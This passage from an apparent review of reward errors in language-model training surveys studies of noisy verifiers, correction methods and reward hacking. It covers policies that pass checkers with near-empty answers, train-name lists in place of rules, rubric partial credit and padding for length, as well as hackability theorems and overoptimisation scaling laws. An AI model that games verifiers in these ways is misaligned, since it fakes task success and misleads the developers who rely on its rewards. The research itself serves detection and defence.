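| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Random, 20% of groups | Within 1 point of 89.0% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Random, 10% of outputs | 86.3%, against 88.4% without errors |
| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, decimal sums | False negatives tied to a format | Delay, similar final accuracy |
| Egashira and colleagues | The same | False positives tied to a keyword | 64.3% or 0.6%, against 85.6% |
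| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | GSM8K | Random, both directions | False negatives more damaging |
| *Rate or Fate?* | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Random, $1-a-b = 0.3$ | 16.0% with mostly false negatives, 14.6% with mostly false positives, 20.8% without errors |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5-billion-parameter model, six benchmarks | Random, 10% in one direction | 47.8 with false negatives, 46.8 with false positives, 48.4 without errors |

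The first disagreement, over whether errors are tolerable at all, arises mostly because the studies injected different kinds of error. The policy can learn to write "python" when that triggers an error, but it cannot learn to trigger a random reversal. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They also found that replacing exact unit tests with the judgements of a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the best score from 90.0% to 70.4%.

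An error can be persistent and still be hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines real test suites that accept the same wrong programs every time. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely affected accuracy on other problems, and that false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently did not learn a general way to write wrong programs that pass the tests.

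The second disagreement may come from how often the policy is already right. According to the formula for $D$, if 80% of outputs are right, a false negative rate of 10% weakens the signal by 20%, while a false positive rate of 10% weakens it by only 6%. If 20% of outputs are right, the false negatives weaken it by 6% and the false positives by 20%. GSM8K is easy for most current models, so there are many right answers that the extractor could reject. In *Rate or Fate?*, even the model trained without errors solved only about a fifth of its problems, which leaves many wrong answers that could be accepted.

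This calculation fits both results, but neither study tested it. It also does not explain *The Illusion of Diversity*, since the two directions of error should do about the same harm when half the outputs are right. The differences in that paper are about a point, and the benchmark scores may not match the success rate on the training problems.

Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, but their design cannot show whether the two kinds of error have different effects. For each group, the program randomly decides whether to turn all passes into failures and, separately, whether to turn all failures into passes. If it does only one of these, every output gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. Swapping the two rates therefore makes no difference.

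False positives seem worse when the policy influences them. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studies models that create their own rewards, for instance by treating the most common answer in a group as right. For the same total number of errors, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and errors that depended on the policy did more harm than independent ones. In one arithmetic experiment, correcting all the false negatives gave a final accuracy of 74.8%, which was lower than the accuracy from correcting only some of the false positives.

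Models also differ in how well they tolerate reward errors, and error rates alone do not explain the difference. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, close to its 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $1-a-b$ was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the evidence that random errors are mostly harmless may not apply to other models.

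### Correcting for known error rates

If the errors are random and someone can estimate their rates, a program can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

The *backward correction* solves the formula for the intended reward:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - a}{1-a-b}$$

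With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.20$, an accepted output gets a reward of 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.07. Right outputs then average 1 and wrong ones average 0. The method needs both error rates, and when $1-a-b$ is small, dividing by it produces very large rewards that make training unstable.

The *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate, $b$. It weights the update from each accepted output by $b$ (0.2 in the example) and from each rejected output by $b-1$ (−0.8). The average weight is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$ for right outputs and $0.05 \times 0.2 - 0.95 \times 0.8 = -0.75$ for wrong ones. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong outputs, and right outputs gain the probability that wrong ones lose.

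The backward correction only shifts and scales the rewards, so GRPO's group-relative normalisation would undo it if it were applied to the rewards first. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and use the corrected rewards directly as the advantages.

To estimate the false negative rate during training, the program sends a random sample of the rejected outputs to a second checker, a small language model. Suppose the rules accept 40 outputs and reject 60, and the program sends 6 of the rejected outputs to the second model. If the second model accepts one of them, the program estimates that about 10 of the 60 rejected outputs were right. Assuming that the 40 accepted outputs are all right, the estimated false negative rate is 10/50, or 20%. An estimate from so few outputs is rough, so the program smooths it over many steps. The second model's mistakes also affect the estimate,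 which will be too high if that model accepts too many outputs.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the added false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another study, the method failed when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

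A correction based on average rates treats all rejected outputs alike, however accurate the estimates are. If the checker always rejects fractions, right answers written as fractions still lose probability to right answers written as decimals. *TinyV* uses the second model more directly, running it on rejected outputs and changing the reward if its verdict differs from the checker's. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised the average score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer. The second model can correct the reward for a particular fraction, but it can also introduce false positives, and the paper does not report how often this happens.

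Egashira and colleagues tried to limit the damage by switching to the exact checker on some steps. When they used it on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. They had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse, and in most cases the model kept producing the trigger while learning to solve the problem.

### When the extractor finds nothing

The designer must decide what reward to give an output with no readable answer. Under a right-or-wrong reward, such an output usually gets zero, the same as a wrong answer. The policy then learns to use the required format only from groups in which some outputs are both readable and right. If all eight outputs in a group are wrong and two are also unreadable, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

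A penalty for unreadable output provides a signal in that case. Plesner and colleagues give −0.25 to an output without a marked block of code, and 0 to code that fails to run. In the group of eight, the two unreadable outputs then have an advantage of −1.73, and the six readable but wrong ones have +0.58. The policy learns the format before it can solve any problem, but the update also reinforces six wrong answers. Plesner and colleagues kept this penalty when they reversed the test results, so the policy could still learn to write a code block even with half the groups reversed. They warn that they cannot fully separate better formatting from better programming in their results.

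The size of the penalty has no effect in a group where all the readable outputs are wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, but it matters when some outputs are right. The factuality reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gives −1 for a wrong format. Suppose a right-or-wrong reward did the same, and the 20% of right outputs that the checker misreads were all ones it could not parse. Right outputs would average $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.60$ instead of 0.80. If wrong outputs still averaged 0.05, the gap between them would shrink from 0.75 to 0.55. An unreadable right answer would also score lower than a readable wrong one.

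The parser itself may also fail. One of the checkers in Xin's tests crashed or timed out on 12.7% of equivalent answers, but was correct every time it returned a verdict. If the training program counts these failures as wrong answers, each one becomes a false negative. Recording them separately would let a designer avoid penalizing the model when the checker failed.

A third option is to reduce the score without removing it. In the text-game experiments, an output with an invalid state gets half of its observation F1 and none of the other reward terms. Accurate predictions still score higher than inaccurate ones even if every state in the group is invalid, so the policy can learn the task and the format together. But an invalid output with a very good prediction can score higher than a valid one with a mediocre prediction.

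*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a two-stage reward for training a model to reason in Japanese and follow a set format. A strict reward for meeting every requirement at once gave the original model almost nothing to learn from. The first stage therefore gave separate credit for the format, reasoning in Japanese and the right answer, so that rewards varied within most batches. The second stage used the strict reward, which started out negative because it rejected many outputs that the first stage had partly rewarded.

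## Are fixed rules or judging models easier to exploit?

A policy exploits a verifier by producing wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The error rates from maths suggest that judging models are easier to exploit, because rules rarely accepted a wrong answer while a language model accepted a third of them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based maths checkers and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. But that figure only covers whether the final answer matches a reference. When the designer wants something that the rule does not check, a policy can satisfy the rule every time without doing the task.

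| Rule | Output that satisfies it without doing the task |
|---|---|
| Format: the output must parse | A valid structure with nothing useful in it |
| Length: the output must have a certain number of words | Filler or repetition |
| Keyword: the output must contain a term | The term in a false or irrelevant sentence |
| Examples: the output must give the right result for each listed case | A list of those results |

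Judging models have other weaknesses. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of training methods, names verbosity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the reader).

### Rewards for length

The early evidence on length comes from training on human preferences. People choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used such reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on three kinds of question. They compared answers of similar length from before and after training. For general questions that needed long answers, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so nearly all of it came from writing more. For conversations, 27% of the gain remained, and for technical questions, 53%.

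They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the answer's length $n$ and a target length $L$:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{n}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length-only reward gives the full score to any text of length $L$. Simulated human raters still preferred answers from the model trained on it to the original model's answers 56% of the time for general questions, 59% for technical questions and 64% for conversations. Training with the learned reward model gave similar rates of 58%, 58% and 63%. The penalty for drifting from the original model probably kept the text sensible, because without it the length-only rates fell to 53% for general questions and 51% for conversations. The simulated raters may also have favoured longer answers.

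In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained for longer than the earlier study and got a different result. Their length reward was the number of words divided by 100, with no upper limit. As a stand-in for the true reward, they scored the answers with a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model. This reference reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the length reward kept rising. Kim and Seo point out that the earlier study trained for at most 400 steps, so it may have stopped before the decline. The earlier study's target length would also have discouraged very long answers.

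They then multiplied the length reward by further terms, one measuring how few three-word sequences the answer repeats and another measuring how similar the answer is to the question in topic. The final version rewards length only for open-ended questions. For questions with a constrained answer, such as how many films are in a series, it rewards similarity to a reference answer instead. The table shows the rank correlation between each proxy and the reference reward over training. The correlation is 1 if the two always rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

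| Proxy reward | Anthropic-HH dataset | AlpacaFarm dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × low repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × low repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Final version | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Rewarding relevance alone did not work either. Rewarding length alone also damaged other abilities, cutting the score on a collection of language tasks from 34.9 to 7.4, while the final version left it at 34.9. However, the relevance terms measure topic, so a false sentence about the right subject can score as well as a true one. The reference reward can also be wrong, because it is only a model's rating.

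### A checker that accepts a list in place of a rule

A program that tests the content of an answer can still fail to check the main requirement. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to give a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

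The same rule can be written in many ways, so the checker applies the model's answer to the trains and tests whether it labels them correctly. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, and some outputs did. Others looked like rules but named particular cars, as in "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

Helff and colleagues tell a rule from a list of names by renaming every train and car and testing the same answer again. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list fails because its names no longer exist. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails with the new ones. The test uses only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

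Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. "Solved" in the table means the answer also passed after renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Solved, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
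| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |

Eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without automatically checked rewards produced no shortcuts. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and about half the outputs from the three Ministral models were not valid logic, so they could not pass either check. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce shortcuts. Two sizes of OLMo-3 produced none, though OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13.

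A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the renamed check. In the first run, the two scores began to diverge around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

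Renaming closes this loophole but not every similar one. A model could still list the eastbound trains by colour and shape instead of by name, and that list would pass both checks. Testing the answer on new trains would expose this loophole too.

### Judges that accept near-empty answers

Judging models can accept outputs that any rule would reject. Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no solution, but a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting them, even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

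The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers on several judges. On questions from mixed subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, and GPT-4o 10%, while o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

Training the judge on this kind of failure helped. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. Judges trained on this mix accepted almost none of the ten answers, and the 7-billion-parameter version still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. The added examples were all opening sentences, so the experiment does not show that the judges would resist other tricks.

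Higher accuracy on ordinary answers does not protect a judge from exploitation. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which raised both the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of accepted answers that were correct. But the policy trained with this judge learned to submit single symbols and meaningless text. After about 450 steps, its reward jumped while its scores from GPT-4o fell. Its best average on maths benchmarks was 55.6, compared with 57.3 for a policy trained with the original judge.

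A judge that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning did better, and its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives the policy more to influence.

### Judges that grade with a rubric

Open-ended questions have no single answer to match, so judges often grade the answers with a rubric, as in the grounded-answer experiments by Wang and colleagues. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

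For each subject, the researchers trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but had no effect on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the *exploitation rate*, which is the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

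| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the rate in medicine also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

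The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy is not exploiting anything new. Once a policy stops improving, it earns fewer new credits fairly, so the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the new credits. But other measures suggest real harm. With the weak judge in medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

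The panel is an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts, using an F1 score averaged over passes and fails. Panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 74.5 to 76.3. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. The weak judge scored only four to six points lower than the strong judge, but the policies trained against it did much worse. Each setup had only one training run.

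A language model sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the error. The examples below are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Advises stopping the drug and calling a doctor" | Advises calling a doctor |
| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | "States that the two drugs interact" | Advises asking a pharmacist before taking both |
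| Match at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | "States that the dose must be halved in kidney disease" | Mentions that kidney disease can affect dosing |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and both subjects and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from grading with rubrics in general. Policies can also exploit a judge's preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, sycophancy and verbosity as common exploits.

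Running a panel at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. A shrinking difference means the policy has learned to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so under the weak judge it could not be used to decide when to stop.

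### Rubrics that leave out what matters

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. Panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they graded without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

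| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a style, and less than 9% to criteria about errors or unwanted content. This creates the same incentive as a coverage reward. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

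The evidence is correlational, because nobody trained a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. The instructions for grading without a rubric may also have widened the gap. Under them, judges had to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That rule is reasonable, but it counts against the style that the rubrics encouraged.

The overall rating fell less after training with the strong judge than with the weak one, but it still fell. In medicine, it dropped by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

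### Which errors a policy finds first

An error affects training only if the policy produces outputs that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. For each kind of degenerate answer, they multiplied the rate at which the policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. They called the result *exposure*.

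At first, only 19 of 174,760 outputs from Lyu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy were such answers, counting all 14 kinds they studied. That is about one every 36 steps at 256 outputs per step. In control runs with no added examples, the policy exploited no flaws in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce each kind more often, at rates they controlled, and trained it against seven judges. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of 33 runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

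All 12 runs used hard prompts. A near-empty answer gets a group-relative advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only +0.38 if the judge also accepts six of the others.

Near-empty answers are therefore hard to find but easy to reuse, because the same few words can work on many questions. A flawed judge may do no harm if the policy never finds them during training. Before fine-tuning, the judge that Huang and colleagues used accepted meaningless symbols in 24% of direct tests, yet their policy did not exploit it in training. When they trained against the fine-tuned judge, the policy found such answers without help, so a low starting rate does not guarantee that a policy won't find them.

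Partial credit on a rubric is much easier to find. A policy learning to answer medical questions will often mention the right topic without making the exact point. The weak judge's exploitation rate in medicine was already 39% at the first check. Each question has its own criteria, so these errors are harder to repeat word for word, but the policy can learn to mention more topics.

A fixed rule's errors are the most repeatable, because the rule always gives the same text the same score. How hard they are to find depends on the rule. A model can exploit a length reward without searching, because almost any two outputs differ in length. The list of trains took about 250 steps to spread. Shortcuts were most common on puzzles that the models could rarely solve properly.

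### Combining a rule with a judge

A verifier that combines a rule and a judge can accept an answer if either accepts it, or only if both do. Compared with using the rule or the judge alone, the first option tends to accept more wrong answers and reject fewer correct ones, and the second tends to do the reverse. The table is based on the error rates Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500 and on the assumption that the rule and the judge make independent errors.

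| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0% | 10.4% |
| Judge alone | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Either accepts | 33.6% | 1.7% |
| Both accept | 0% | 24.9% |

Huang and colleagues used the "either" design, in which the judge checks only answers that the rule rejects. With a judge that had no special training, this raised the average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3 and made training about 26% longer. *TinyV* also uses a model to recheck rejected answers, many of which fail the rule because the answer or the reference contains ordinary words. But near-empty answers also fail the rule, so the judge checks them too. The fine-tuned judge that accepted meaningless text was part of this kind of hybrid.

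Requiring outputs to pass a second check can block a known exploit. In *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted them. Adding a separate style check stopped the exploit. But a narrow rule may only lead the policy to a different exploit. Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of degenerate answer in four runs, and in each run the policy exploited a different kind.

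*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines a rule's verdict with a learned model's graded score. The policy can then learn even when every answer in a group gets the same verdict, but in those cases the signal comes entirely from the learned model and includes its biases.

Combining a fixed rule with a judging model cannot enforce a requirement that neither one checks. If the rule tests only the format and the judge's rubric has no criterion for false claims, a well-formatted answer loses no reward for false claims, however many it contains.

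## When does an error in the reward do harm?

A verifier that accepts wrong outputs throughout a training run may or may not ruin the run. Theory helps explain when it does, but most of that theory covers any system trained on an imperfect reward, so each result needs checking before it is applied to rewards computed from text.

### Policies that two rewards rank in opposite orders

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the strictest account. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average true and proxy rewards of a policy $\pi$. The two rewards are *hackable* if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

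$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and 0 for the kitchen, never ranks two cleaning plans in the wrong order. A proxy that rewards only the attic can, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone, which is worth 1, and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2.

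The keyword rule for the locked door is hackable too. Suppose one policy writes "The front door is locked" 60% of the time and the paraphrase about the key 40% of the time. All its sentences are true, but its average keyword reward is 0.6. Another policy writes "The front door is locked" 80% of the time and "The front door is no longer locked" 20% of the time. Its average keyword reward is 1, although a fifth of its sentences are false.

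The main theorem is that hackability is almost unavoidable. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open* subset, which roughly means that the probabilities of some policy in the set can change slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. An unhackable proxy must then rank the policies in the same order as the true reward, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not help, because the restricted set also contains an open subset.

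For a language model answering one prompt, the proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward only if the two rewards are equal up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Ranking every output correctly is not enough. Suppose three descriptions have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that always writes the middle description has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.9. A policy that writes the best one 60% of the time and the worst one 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

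Training on that proxy for long enough should still lead to the best description, so a hackable pair need not cause harm. The theorem proves that a harmful change in policy exists, but training may never make that change. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to reach. The proofs assume a finite environment, and a real language model cannot adjust the probability of every output independently, so the theorem applies to it only approximately.

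The paper also claimed that some useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition by requiring that the policies' *visit counts*, which measure how often each policy takes each action in each situation, not all lie on one line. Two policies are enough to show the problem. If the true reward ranks one above the other, any proxy that doesn't rank them equally must either match that ranking completely or reverse it.

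*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the optimised one and a reference. A developer needs to know whether a particular training run made the model worse, and this comparison is closer to that question.

### True reward against distance from the starting model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled.

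They optimised against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n selection*, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For each method, they fitted a curve relating the gold reward to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$. The last two rows of the table follow from the formulas.

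| | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and between proxies. A larger $\beta$ means an earlier and lower peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

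Larger proxy models and more training data both gave better gold rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. A penalty on that distance had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much farther from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method isn't necessarily safe for the other.

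Random noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold reward falls. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a fixed share of any rise in the proxy is real:

$$\text{real share} = \frac{\text{variance of the true reward}}{\text{variance of the true reward} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

If the true reward and the error have equal variances, half of the rise in the proxy reward is a rise in the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in true reward mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

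These curves may also apply to rewards that a program computes from the text. Kim and Seo's length reward is a fixed rule, and it produced a similar rise and fall. But the starting model may already often produce text that a rule scores wrongly, in which case the true reward could fall from the first step.

A more basic limit is that the gold model scores the same answer as the proxy, so the curves compare one score computed from text with another. Neither score could reveal the false notes of run D in the locked-door example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say the main limitation of their work is the mismatch between labels and what people actually want.

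*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of decline in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

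Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the limit on the KL divergence and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

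$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If $p$ is 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to $4.2\sigma$, and ten times as many allow $4.7\sigma$. The largest useful value of $K$ rises from 8.7 to 11.0. When $K$ exceeds this value, the policy moves further from the starting model without any more information about which answers are better. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

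A fixed rule has no counterpart to $M$. More preference data can correct a learned reward model, but an error in a keyword rule remains until someone rewrites the rule.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal only at the start

People usually choose a proxy because it works on the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. A proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that a *base policy* produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy had.

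In the traffic example, the true goal is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, but this correlation breaks down when the controlled cars optimise for speed. The definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1, and sets a clear threshold for harm.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more lenient than the others. If the true reward rises from 0.80 to 0.93 and then falls to 0.85 while the proxy keeps rising, the two rewards are hackable and the model is past its peak true reward. But under their definition no reward hacking has occurred, because the true reward is still above its starting value.

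A high correlation at the start does not settle what happens next. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences about locked doors:

| | Contains the keyword | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| True | 70 | 10 |
| False | 5 | 15 |

Before training, the correlation between the keyword reward and truth is 0.58. If training makes every sentence contain the keyword but doesn't change the proportion of keyword sentences that are true, the share of true sentences rises from 80% to 93%. With the same starting correlation, the share falls below 80% if training makes more than a fifth of the keyword sentences false.

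Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can guarantee an improvement. If $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ are the gains in the two rewards, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy, the bound is

$$G_{\text{true}} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

$\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies' behaviour differs. For one prompt, it is the sum of $\pi(y)^2/\pi_0(y)$ over all outputs $y$, minus 1, where $\pi_0$ is the base policy. When $r = 0.8$ and the proxy gains one standard deviation at $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward gains at least half a standard deviation. If the proxy instead gains two standard deviations at $\chi^2 = 16$, the lower bound is −0.5, so improvement is not guaranteed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on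 this framework, sets the strength of the penalty to the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so weaker proxies need stronger penalties.

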